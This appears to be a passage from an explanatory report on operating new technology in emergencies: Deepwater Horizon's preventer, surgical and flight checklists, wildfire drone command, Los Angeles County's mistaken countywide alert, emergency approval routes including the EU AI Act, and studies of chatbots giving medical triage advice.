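The rig's maintenance records were unreliable and incomplete. A condition assessment in April 2010 recorded new batteries in all three of the rig's pods, including a spare. Transocean's records suggested that one pod had gone two and a half years without a battery change, though the manufacturer recommended changing them every year. BP's investigators also found records of maintenance on the preventer for times when it was underwater and out of reach. Transocean destroyed its test records at the end of each well.

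A backup is worth much less when its faults are hidden. Suppose each pod develops a fault about once every two years, independently of the other. If the fault shows up on a screen and the crew repairs it within a week, each pod is out of action about 1% of the time, and both are out together about 0.01% of the time. If faults are found only at a yearly inspection of both pods, each is out about 21% of the time and both about 6%. The pods fail equally often in both cases, but the chance that neither works is about 600 times greater in the second. The real risk may have been higher, because the same people or the same bad procedure can miswire both pods.

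*Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (Det Norske Veritas, 2011) recommended work on the status of backup controls and on how a blowout preventer indicates what it has done in an emergency. An instruction such as "close the middle ram" is hard to follow safely if the operator cannot find out whether the ram is already closed.

### Checklists in the operating room

Accurate documents can still be useless if nobody can find the right line in time. The best experimental evidence on this comes from surgery.

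*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals in a realistic simulator. The teams dealt with 106 emergencies in total, such as cardiac arrest, severe bleeding, a dangerous allergic reaction and an air bubble in the bloodstream. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others. Observers recorded whether the team carried out the key steps for each crisis.

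| | Key steps missed |
|---|---|
| From memory | 23% |
| With checklists | 6% |

Every team did better with the checklists. Afterwards, 97% of the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

Comparing each team with itself is a strong design, because a good team cannot make the checklists look better than they are. The effect is also too large to be luck. But the researchers scored the teams on the kind of steps the checklists contained, which favours the checklists, and a simulator cannot show how many patients would have lived. The teams also knew they were in a study and had the checklists in the room.

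The participants were professionals who already knew how to do each step, and the checklist served as a reminder. This is good evidence that skilled people forget things in a crisis, but not that a checklist can teach a novice to carry out a step for the first time. For an untrained operator, each line has to be an action that the lesson has already covered or one simple enough to need no lesson.

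### Handbooks for pilots

Airline crews carry a quick-reference handbook, a set of short procedures for abnormal situations. Pilots find the right procedure by the warning message or symptom, not by the name of the broken part. They memorize a few urgent actions and do those first. Then one pilot reads the rest while the other flies. In many procedures, the next step depends on whether the last one worked.

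The order of the steps can matter as much as their content. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after take-off from New York, and the crew landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The procedure for losing both engines assumed that an airliner would be high up, with plenty of time to restart them. The crew had about three and a half minutes and got through roughly a third of the procedure, so they never reached the part about landing on water. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it.

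The Deepwater Horizon's crew had a similar problem with their own handbook. When gas is rushing up towards a rig, the crew can send it overboard or through a separator on board. The National Commission found that the overboard line came only at step nine of Transocean's list for gas in the pipe, after actions such as monitoring the flow. The crew had six to nine minutes at most between the mud bursting onto the rig floor and the first explosion. They used the separator, which vented gas onto the rig. Sending the gas overboard might not have prevented the explosion, but it would probably have given them more time.

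Whoever writes a procedure should time how long a person takes to read and carry out the steps. If that takes four minutes and the fastest version of the emergency lasts three, the vital action has to come before the three-minute mark. The procedure can usually begin with a question that separates the fast case from the slow one, such as "Is mud coming over the rig floor?"

### Short manuals

A handbook assumes that its readers know the machine, but in the early 1980s John Carroll, a psychologist at IBM, studied office workers who were new to word processors. He found that they rarely read the manual from the beginning. Instead, they tried to do real work, made mistakes, and then could not find out how to recover.

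Carroll and colleagues (1987) designed what they called a minimal manual. It left out most of the overviews and explanations, started people on real tasks straight away, and gave much more space to recognising and correcting errors. It also made readers look at the screen as they worked instead of blindly following the text. In an experiment, people learned the basic skills in about 40% less time than with the standard manual.

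Not everything in Carroll's approach carries over to emergencies. He wanted learners to explore, and at a keyboard the worst result of a wrong guess is usually a lost letter, but nobody should explore the controls of a blowout preventer. His treatment of errors is more useful, because an operator most needs a document just after something has gone wrong. At that point, "If the arm will not move, check that the screen says ARM" helps more than a paragraph on the control system.

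Instructions can also be too short. Woods and Sarter's criticism of recipes for airline automation applies to any short guide that leaves out the reasons for its steps. A few words of explanation are worth including when they help the reader adapt, as in "Keep the cable behind the robot, because it cannot cut itself free."

### What "can climb stairs" means

The most misleading claims in a sales brochure are often true. A robot that "can climb stairs" may have done so only once, on a dry wooden staircase, with its designer at the controls.

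The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked with the standards body ASTM International to turn such claims into measurements. Their test methods for response robots use apparatus that other laboratories can build, including ramps, gaps, hurdles and stairs with landings. The operator drives the robot without seeing it directly. Testers count successful repetitions and record the time, so a buyer can compare two robots on the same obstacle.

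Ten repetitions without a failure is a common target. By the earlier formula for consecutive successes, ten such runs show with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 76% of the time on the stairs used in the test, but not that it can climb stairs covered in dust and cable.

The result also depends on the driver. Makers usually supply an expert, because the aim is to find out what the machine can do. An agency can then test other people on the same apparatus and express a trainee's performance as a percentage of the expert's. An emergency operator needs that percentage more than the expert's score. A useful entry would read, "Stairs at 35 degrees, dry: expert 10 out of 10, people with one hour's training 6 out of 10. Needs a landing at least 1.3 metres wide." (These figures are invented.) The landing width would have helped the crew whose robot got stuck on a landing at Fukushima.

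### A one-page sheet

The table below is an instruction sheet for an imaginary search drone, written for someone who has had an hour's lesson. US regulators require fact sheets for medical devices that they authorise in emergencies, but few robots come with anything comparable.

| Heron search drone, number 7 | Ana Ruiz checked this sheet against this drone on 2 November |
|---|---|
| To stop it | Press the red button once. The drone stops and hovers. Do not hold the button down: after three seconds the motors stop and the drone falls. |
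| If it loses contact | It hovers for 30 seconds, climbs to ____ metres and flies back to where it took off. Before launch, fill in the height and tell the air coordinator. |
| What it is for | Finding people on open ground at night with a heat camera. |
| Where it fails | In tests it found 27 of 30 heated dummies on open ground, but only 11 of 30 under trees. If you see nothing in a wood, somebody may still be there. Do not fly in rain. |
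| Modes (top left of screen) | HAND: you steer. SEARCH: it flies over the area you drew, and the sticks do nothing. HOME: it is coming back. The red button works in all three. |
| Software and changes | Version 4.2, installed 28 October. HOME now climbs before it turns; version 4.1 turned first. We fitted a spare camera on 1 November, and the zoom does not work. |
| Help | Duty engineer, day or night: ____. Person on site who knows this drone: ____. |
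| If anything here does not match | Do not launch. Call the engineer. |

The line on stopping comes first because people will look for it in a hurry. The sheet gives test results as counts, such as "27 of 30" rather than "90%", so that readers can see how much testing was done. The result on open ground is fairly good evidence, since a camera with a true success rate of 80% would do at least this well only about 12% of the time.

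The height for the return flight is left blank because a printed figure could be wrong for the site, as the old altitude limit was at Kilauea. Having to write it in also makes the crew think about helicopters and power lines.

The entry on changes is the one most likely to be missing from a real sheet, and the one the Deepwater Horizon pilots needed most. It covers this particular drone, including the spare camera, because a general description of the model would list a zoom that doesn't work on this one. It also describes what the old version did, because experienced pilots might still expect it.

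A clearly laid-out sheet can still be wrong. If the pilots in the Gulf had held a well-designed card reading "Port 3: middle pipe ram", they would have gone to the wrong ram faster and with more confidence. The sheet therefore names a person who compared it with the machine. That person should press the red button and switch off the controller in a safe place, and watch what happens. Whoever changes the drone should also update the sheet before anyone flies again. Old copies have to be removed, because someone could easily use the wrong version if there are two in the same vehicle.

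An agency should test the sheet on people who have never seen the drone. It could give the sheet to five of them, have them wear gloves while a colleague talks to them, and ask them to stop the drone in flight and say what it will do if the signal drops. If two of them make the same mistake, the fault is in the sheet.

### System cards as operator documents

AI developers publish documents that sound similar. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short description of a trained model's intended uses, its performance across different groups and conditions, and its known limits. The system cards that leading developers publish with major language models in 2026 are much longer, often well over a hundred pages, and concentrate on capability tests, safeguards against misuse, and signs of deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour.

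Someone who had to use such a model in an emergency control room that afternoon would find some answers there:

| Question on the one-page sheet | In a typical system card |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | In general terms |
| Where does it fail? | Partly: scores on standard tests, but seldom on the operator's own task |
| What modes does it have? | The model's own settings, but not those of the control room's software |
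| What happens if contact drops? | No |
| How do I stop it? | No |
| Which version is this, and what has changed? | The version tested, but not which one the control room is running |
| Whom do I call? | No |

The organisation that assembles the tool has to write the sheet, because the company that trained the model cannot know what a fire service's contractor has connected it to, just as a battery maker could not have described the wiring at Macondo. It would therefore be unfair to blame developers for most of the gaps. The model's system card is a good source for the sheet. It may report results on invented facts, or on hidden instructions in documents that the model reads, and somebody could check these on the local task in a quiet month and then copy them into "Where it fails".

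A system card also has a different purpose, which is to let researchers, customers and governments judge whether the developer should have released the model. That purpose justifies its length. A one-page version would make that judgement harder and would still leave out the telephone number.

### Where checklists stop helping

The operating-room results came from a simulator, and checklists have a more mixed record in ordinary use. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist covers routine operations, not crises. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced. But when Ontario had hospitals adopt surgical checklists, a study of 101 of them found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change. The Ontario hospitals had less room to improve, and some staff may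 also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. A crew ordered to use a sheet it has never practiced with may do the same.

An operator steering a robot through rubble cannot study a page at the same time, so a second person should read the steps aloud and listen for the operator's reply. Someone working alone can perhaps read only one or two lines, which is another reason to put the instructions for stopping the machine at the top.

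The hardest case is an emergency that the checklist's writer did not foresee. A checklist starts from a diagnosis, and a confident reader with the wrong diagnosis will quickly carry out the wrong steps. At Macondo, no checklist could have prepared the pilots for a half-closed ram on a buckled pipe, because nobody knew about it at the time. A good procedure can still describe what the operator should see after each important step. It can also instruct operators who don't see it to stop, leave the machine in a safe state if there is one, and call the person who knows how it is actually connected.

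## Who may authorise and command a new system

The engineer who knows how a machine is connected usually has no authority to decide what it should do. A deployment can fail, even with a sound machine and a competent operator, if nobody has settled who orders the machine's use, who receives what it produces, and who can stop it. After Hurricane Michael, two drones nearly collided because two squads were mapping overlapping areas. The task forces at the World Trade Center avoided such confusion by taking the robot crews under their own command.

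Wildfires are a good case for studying the problem because fire services have a strict command system and new machines keep arriving from outside it.

### How a wildfire is commanded

American fire services use the Incident Command System, which California agencies developed after departments struggled to work together during the 1970 fire season. One incident commander is in charge overall, and each firefighter reports to one supervisor. If a fire crosses boundaries, the agencies involved form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives.

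Aircraft have their own chain of command. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, can close the airspace around a fire to other traffic. An air tactical group supervisor, who usually circles above the fire in a small plane, tells tankers and helicopters where and when to fly inside that airspace. Pilots need radio contact and a clearance to enter.

A drone crew has to work within both chains of command. The people running the fire have to request the flight and decide what the crew should look for, and the air supervisor has to clear the flight before the crew launches. The drone pilot also has to stay on the radio and land if a helicopter needs the airspace.

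Permission to use a new system can depend on officials far from the emergency. In August 2013, a California National Guard Predator drone began flying over the Rim Fire near Yosemite, 11 days after the fire started. The pilots already knew the aircraft, but the flights needed approval from the US Secretary of Defense and clearance from the FAA. The drone soon showed commanders a flare-up they would otherwise have seen later.

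### What fire crews do with drones

Crews use small drones mainly to map the edge of a fire, find heat, and start fires. A thermal camera can see hot spots through smoke and at night, when most crewed aircraft are on the ground. To start a fire, the drone drops plastic spheres containing a chemical that reacts with injected glycol and ignites within about a minute. Crews use these fires to burn off vegetation in a wildfire's path or to carry out a planned burn in a quiet season. Helicopters also do ignition work, flying low and slowly with people on board, and a US Forest Service employee died when one crashed during a planned burn in Texas in 2019.

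Who is in command matters most when a drone lights fires, because igniting the wrong hillside can trap a crew, while a mapping mistake only wastes a flight. On a planned burn, the burn boss is in charge and decides where the fire goes. The drone pilot should not drop anything without the burn boss's order, even if the pilot has the best view of the ground.

Wildfire drone pilots are usually trained. United States law requires only a 60-question multiple-choice test, with no flying, for paid drone work, but federal fire agencies add their own course, and pilots complete supervised assignments on real fires before they work alone. The person receiving the pictures is more often the newcomer. Murphy predicted this in AOPA's 2017 interview *Five questions for Robin Murphy*. She expected drones to need less joystick work, while "more and more people" would need the data and want to direct the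 drone. Several people with a legitimate interest in one drone can easily give it conflicting orders.

The worst recent mishap involved somebody with no place in either chain. On 9 January 2025, a private drone hit a Super Scooper, an aircraft that scoops up water and drops it on fires, over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The drone's owner had launched it from a parking structure to look at the fire and lost sight of it after it had flown more than 2,500 metres. The collision made a hole in the aircraft's wing and put it out of service for several days, but nobody was hurt. It shows why a rule should keep out all drones except those the air supervisor has cleared, even if that can look like bureaucracy to a volunteer with a good drone who wants to help.

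### When a machine finds the fire

Before a detection system is used, someone has to decide who will receive its alerts. In California, software checks images from more than 1,000 cameras for smoke and reports possible fires to the state fire service's command centres, where staff look at the image before sending anyone. FireSat, a planned group of satellites, the first of which reached orbit in March 2025, is meant to detect fires only about five metres across. The camera network has an obvious recipient with the power to dispatch an engine, but a new satellite service might send its detections to a state agency, a county and a power company at once, and each could assume that another was responding.

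In the 2025 wildfire tests, a ground operator controlled an autonomous Black Hawk from a tablet. On a real fire, that operator could move a large aircraft through crowded airspace, but the air supervisor would still have authority over its movements. The helicopter's software therefore has to let the supervisor delay or cancel a flight, and the operator has to know that the supervisor's radio orders override the plan on the screen. The tests did not show how this would work with several other aircraft overhead.

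### The alert that went to a whole county

On the same afternoon as the Super Scooper's collision, Los Angeles County tried to warn people near another new fire, the Kenneth Fire, that they might have to leave, but the warning went to almost every phone in the county of nearly 10 million people. The software that sent it was mostly conventional and did not decide whom to evacuate. The case is still closely relevant to AI tools because the software was new, few people could use it, and the county's reviewers later criticised the rules about who was in charge.

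Los Angeles County (2025) explained in a letter to Congressman Robert Garcia how the system was supposed to work. The company Genasys supplied two products, EVAC and ALERT. EVAC divides the county into numbered zones, so a commander in the field can name an area without drawing it. ALERT sends messages to phones in the chosen zones through a federal gateway. Before the county had zones, staff drew each area by hand and moved files between several systems, which was slow and led to mistakes.

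At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January, staff chose the right area and sent the alert. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) traces the error to the outline of that area, which never reached the federal gateway's phone channel. Without an outline, the alert covered the whole county. The software did not warn staff that the outline was missing. Genasys believes a network disruption caused the failure.

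The staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds, and a corrected message followed 20 minutes later. This was faster than the response to a false nuclear alert in Ontario in 2020, which took 108 minutes to correct, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro. Cancelling an alert stops it from reaching more phones but does not tell people who have already read it to stay at home, so the delay in sending the correction probably mattered more than the delay in cancelling.

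Better training would not have prevented the error. Los Angeles County knew of nothing on the screen that could have shown staff what was about to happen. Genasys could not reproduce the fault but traced it to the newer version of its user interface. The company has since added a warning that appears when an alert is about to go to the whole county.

That warning is a sensible compromise, because if the software refused to send an alert without an outline, a network fault could leave people in a fire's path with no alert. But a tired person who sees the same box every time will soon click through it without reading. The box would work better if it appeared only for very large areas and showed the number of people, as in "This will go to 10 million people". The county could also require a second person to approve any countywide message, as long as one is always on duty.

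### How new the software was

Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*, a Los Angeles Times story, reconstructs the changeover from archived alerts and contracts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | The county sends its first test alert with the new software |
| Late November | The contract for the old software, CodeRED, ends |
| 9 December | First real alerts, for a fire in Malibu |
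| 7 January 2025 | The Palisades, Eaton and Hurst fires start |
| 9 January | The mistaken countywide alert |
| 10 January | The state starts sending the county's phone alerts |
| 30 January | The county returns to the new software |

Three weeks passed between the first test and the first real use. Riverside County had run the same product beside its old one for about a year, sending each real alert through the old system and then simulating it in the new one. Monterey County also tested for a long time and found a fault that stopped it from sending any alerts. When Los Angeles County last changed its software, in 2017, its emergency director asked for a five-month overlap.

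The county had some reason for confidence because it had used the company's zone maps for years and the Malibu alerts went out correctly. Hager and colleagues point out that robots take longer to adapt and make reliable than many software applications, so an agency that would never put a new robot to work in three weeks might not hesitate to deploy a new program that quickly.

A longer trial might still have missed this fault. If it affected one alert in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 39% in 50 test alerts (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87% in 200. If it occurred only when the network failed at the wrong moment, tests on a quiet day might never have produced it. A year of parallel running protects well against common faults but only weakly against rare ones, so the team also has to practise what it will do when an alert goes wrong.

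Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports from an outside review that only four staff members had training on the software when the fires began. The head of the county's Office of Emergency Management told the Los Angeles Times that "everyone that used it was trained". Both statements can be true, because the alert records show four people sending messages. Neither gives the hours of instruction, so it is unclear whether the four were untrained operators in the strict sense.

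According to Firehouse, one official sent every county alert for three fires between 7 p.m. on 7 January and 7 a.m. the next day, and had never before used the software to send an alert in an emergency. A more experienced colleague was out of town at a training event. Four trained people may be enough for a normal week, but they cannot cover several fires around the clock for long.

### Who was supposed to decide

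Fire and sheriff's officers in the field chose the areas to evacuate and told a county representative at the command post. The representative phoned or texted a colleague in the emergency operations centre, who entered the zones and sent the alert to the public. Associated Press reports that the process took 20 to 30 minutes, down from 30 to 60 under the old arrangement.

A fire moving at 3 kilometres an hour covers 1 to 1.5 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes. The people at the start of the chain therefore had to name the zones that the fire would reach half an hour later, often without knowing exactly where it was. Better software at the last link could do little to help. Los Angeles County reports in a list of its improvements that it now warns the zones next to those it orders people to leave, at the direction of the incident's commanders, which makes some allowance for the delay.

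The most serious failure of those days was a missing alert in Altadena. Zones east of Lake Avenue received several evacuation orders on the first night of the Eaton Fire, but zones to the west received none until almost 3:30 a.m. All 17 of the deaths then known had occurred on the west side. Firehouse leaves open whether officials failed to order the alerts, the software failed, or the staff did not know the software well enough.

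A software fault seems the least likely of the three explanations, because the same program was sending alerts to the zones across the street. An overloaded operator or an order that nobody gave is more plausible. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county commissioned, found no single point of failure. It attributed the problems to gaps in "decision authority and process clarity" and a lack of resources. Los Angeles County's summary of the review (2025) adds that wind had grounded the aircraft that could have shown where the fire was. It acknowledges a clear gap in the move to the new software but concludes that this did not seem to cause significant problems during the fires.

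The zone map may have made the evacuation worse. Lake Avenue was a boundary for many zones, so a decision about one side left out the other. Inyo County, which used the same company's zones, had moved some of its boundaries because it would never evacuate only one side of a main street. Whoever draws such a map makes part of a later commander's decision, so the commander should check the map before the fire season.

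Bloomberg Law's *Emergency Alerts Company Sued Over 18 Deaths in LA Fire* (2025) reports that lawyers for victims of the Eaton Fire sued Genasys for failing to send timely warnings. But the county says its own staff send the alerts when commanders ask for them. Genasys could be liable for a fault in its product, but it is hard to see how it could have sent a warning that no official had requested.

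### Stopping the messages

The county could cancel its alert but could not stop phones from receiving old warnings into the next day. In ABC News' *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*, an official reports that no alerts were active and that all efforts to control the error had failed.

The congressional inquiry found technical causes, including overloaded networks and messages without unique identifiers. It rejected the county's initial suspicion that phone masts were sending out stored messages as their power came back. The causes it found were in systems that the county did not run. An agency that takes on a new tool should therefore find out which parts it can switch off itself, and get a telephone number for whoever controls the rest.

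The county had a fallback. From 10 January, its staff chose the area and wrote the message, and the state sent it through CodeRED, the product the county had given up about six weeks earlier. This added a step, but it allowed the county to take its own software out of use while residents could still be warned.

Nobody outside Genasys seems to have confirmed what caused the original error. The congressional report suggested that the county's reviewers look further into the company's explanation. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* found that the 130-page review did not mention the countywide alert. One official said the alert concerned the Kenneth Fire, while the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. This is a poor reason, since the alert also reached people threatened by those two fires. The county's information centre gave another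 reason, that the congressional report had already dealt with the matter.

The new software entered service quickly without needing an emergency exemption. Congress had told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to improve its alert gateway, but five years later the agency had still not fully set up certification for users and software suppliers, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia. Aircraft, medical devices and some AI systems must pass checks before entering service, but the law provides ways to bypass these checks in an emergency.

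### Emergency flight approvals

A US drone pilot who wants to fly in closed airspace, or otherwise outside the normal rules, can ask the FAA for expedited approval through its Special Governmental Interest process. The pilot must already hold a drone certificate, or the pilot's organisation must already hold an FAA authorisation. The request describes the aircraft, place, height and time. If the FAA agrees, it amends the existing permission for that operation only. By 1 September 2017, a week after Hurricane Harvey reached Texas, the FAA had granted 43 such approvals.

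The FAA's approval is narrow and temporary. A named person remains responsible, because every flight under the ordinary drone rules has a remote pilot in command. The incident's commanders have to check whether the pilot has used the camera before and whether anyone at the disaster wants the pictures, because the FAA does not.

Some people will abuse any quick approval route. Murphy told AOPA that some companies used emergency or humanitarian work to justify getting around regulations. She was also astonished that her group was still offering free drone flights to agencies that could not adopt drones or were afraid to. Slow approval would make it even harder for those agencies to use drones, so it makes more sense to keep approval quick and have the incident's commanders confirm that they asked for the flight.

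### Emergency use authorisation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow an unapproved medical product, or a new use of an approved one, once the health secretary declares that circumstances justify it. The FDA must find that the product may be effective, which is a much lower standard than the one for normal approval. It must also find that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

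In March 2020, as hospitals feared running out of ventilators, the FDA authorised substitutes, including ventilators not cleared for sale in the United States and anaesthesia machines modified to support patients' breathing. The machines were often familiar to somebody in the hospital but not to the people who now had to use them. An anaesthesia machine is designed for an operating room, where an anaesthetist stays with the patient, but an intensive-care nurse may have several patients.

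The FDA required fact sheets for staff and patients in return. The law behind them requires, as far as practicable, that staff learn that the authorisation is for an emergency, what the significant known and potential benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. Product manuals don't normally include the last item, but it is valuable because readers can easily take a manual's silence about some condition as reassurance. A fire service could ask for the same information about a drone or a smoke detector, such as whether anyone has tested it in heavy rain.

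A fact sheet from a manufacturer or regulator cannot name the person in a particular hospital who may take the machine out of use, so the hospital has to add that. The authorisation can last a long time because it continues until the FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the declaration. The declaration for devices outlasted the federal public health emergency, which ended in May 2023.

In March 2020 the FDA also tried an even shorter route, letting companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests after checking the tests themselves and notifying the agency. Many poor tests reached the market, and in May the FDA began requiring commercial makers to apply for authorisation. A regulator can correct a shortcut like this only if it learns quickly what has gone wrong.

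### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to show that the systems meet its requirements before they go into use, a process called conformity assessment. High-risk uses include software that dispatches fire engines and ambulances or decides which emergencies take priority. Under Article 46, reproduced in RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national supervisory authority may allow a system into use before the assessment is complete "for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health". The permission lasts for a limited period, and the maker must still complete the assessment without undue delay.

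In urgent cases, the police or a civil protection authority may start using the system and request permission during or after its use. If the supervisory authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Results are hard to discard once a dispatcher has acted on them, for example by sending an ambulance to one house and not another.

"Without undue delay" in Article 46 could mean a day or a month. The Act is stricter with police who use live facial recognition in urgent cases, such as searching for a missing person. They may begin without prior authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. Article 46 would be better with the same limit, since a civil protection agency should be able to send a short form within a day.

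A system that takes the shortcut skips the assessment procedure, but the people who build and use it keep their duties. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

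Of competence, training and authority, authority matters most in an emergency. A competent, trained dispatcher who sees that the software has ranked two calls wrongly still cannot do the job if changing the order requires a manager's permission. Staff in Los Angeles had the reverse problem, because they could cancel the alert within three minutes but had no way to see the error before they sent it.

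These duties do not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, they delay the duties by 16 months for the listed high-risk uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A European fire service that buys dispatch software before December 2027 therefore has little need for the shortcut, because most of the requirements it would bypass are not yet in force.

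The amendments also weakened Article 4, which already applied and covers what the Act calls AI literacy. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that strict duties did not suit every organisation and were a burden, especially on smaller ones. This change is hard to reconcile with the guide's claim that nothing already in force was rolled back.

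The change is reasonable for a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters, but it removes a useful pressure on emergency agencies, because Article 4 covers every AI system, including the many that are not high-risk. An alert program like the one in Los Angeles might well not be on the high-risk list, since it warns residents and does not dispatch anyone. Articles 14, 26 and 46 mostly do not apply to drones either, because the Act leaves AI in aircraft largely to aviation law.

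### What to ask for in return

The three shortcuts ask for different things:

| | When it ends | What users must report | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency approval | At the time stated | Serious injuries and costly damage, within 10 days | The remote pilot in command, for the flight only |
| FDA emergency authorisation | When officials end or revoke it | Harm to patients, under the conditions the FDA sets | The hospital decides |
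| Article 46 of the AI Act | After a limited period | Serious incidents, under the Act's general rules | An overseer with authority, under Article 26 |

An agency does not have to wait for a regulator to combine the best of these. Before it uses a new system, it can write a short order of its own. This one is for an imaginary heat-detecting drone on a wildfire:

| Question | Order |
|---|---|
| What is the drone for? | Finding heat outside the northern fire line, at night |
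| Who may order a flight? | The night operations chief, after the air supervisor clears the airspace |
| Who receives the result? | The northern crew's supervisor, by radio, within five minutes; the planning section, as a map, by 5 a.m. |
| Who can stop it? | Anyone on the air radio channel. Only the air supervisor can clear it to fly again. |
| When does this order end? | At 6 a.m. on 14 August |
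| What must the pilot report? | Every lost signal, every aircraft that came too close and every fire the drone missed, by noon |

The order lets only one person start a flight but allows many people to stop it. A mistaken landing wastes a few minutes of searching, but a mistaken launch can kill a helicopter crew. The same rule would be dangerous for an alert system, because stopping it can leave people without a warning. Fewer people should be able to stop an alert system, and they should first make sure that another way of sending messages is ready, as Los Angeles did with the state.

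The purpose of an expiry date is to make someone ask, at each renewal, whether the system is working. Renewing the order in the middle of a fire can be a nuisance, but after a week of nightly renewals the agency will have a small record on which to base the answer. If people's lives depend on the software continuously, shutting it off on a fixed date could be worse than running it with a known fault, so the order should set a review date and leave the system running until somebody decides otherwise.

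Reports should go to someone who neither bought nor built the system, and should cover errors that did no harm. In Los Angeles, the company explained its own fault but the county's review left it out, so Riverside, Monterey and the other counties with the same software learned less than they could have.

Having a named commander is the hardest condition to maintain, because people change shifts and fires move from one agency's land to another's. The order should therefore name a post rather than a person, and give the radio channel for reaching whoever holds it. At each change of shift, the outgoing commander can use the handover briefing to explain which new systems are flying, who asked for them, and when their permission expires.

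## Language-model assistants and AI agents in emergencies

Anyone who can write a sentence can instruct a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT, which has no joystick and few settings to learn. Users still have to supply the right facts, judge the answer and notice when something has gone wrong. With an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, someone must also decide what it may access or change.

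### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well ordinary people do the first two of these jobs. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each read one or two of ten medical scenarios as if at home with the symptoms. Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

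Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. People in the control group, who had no chatbot, could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
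| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people with a model |

The 48% is calculated from Bean and colleagues' finding that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users' share of 34.5% means odds of 0.345 / 0.655 ≈ 0.53. The control group's odds were therefore 0.53 × 1.76 ≈ 0.93, which is a share of about 48%.

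The chatbots made people worse at naming the problem and no better at deciding whether to call an ambulance. Participants as a whole chose the right course of action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. This drop of some 26 percentage points occurred because users left out details or the models misinterpreted them. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

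Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Another conversation contained part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which is useful in Britain.

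Developers often test assistants on simulated patients, which are language models playing the part. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their scores on a scenario barely predicted how real people would do on it. A fire service that buys an assistant because of such a test therefore has little evidence of how well its own callers would do with it.

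The main reason for caution about these results is their age. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are several generations old. The participants were also calm, so the results look better than they would in an emergency.

### Newer models

Companies have since released products made for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion, and collected 960 answers. In 33 of the 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed to go to hospital at once.

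Those 64 answers covered only two illnesses, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the product got the urgency right all 128 times. The failure rate of about half therefore doesn't apply to emergencies in general.

The test also made the product choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same emergency cases through six leading general-purpose models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When they rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, 50% were not urgent enough, but all of those answers recommended seeing a doctor the same day. In 60% of the free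 answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report.

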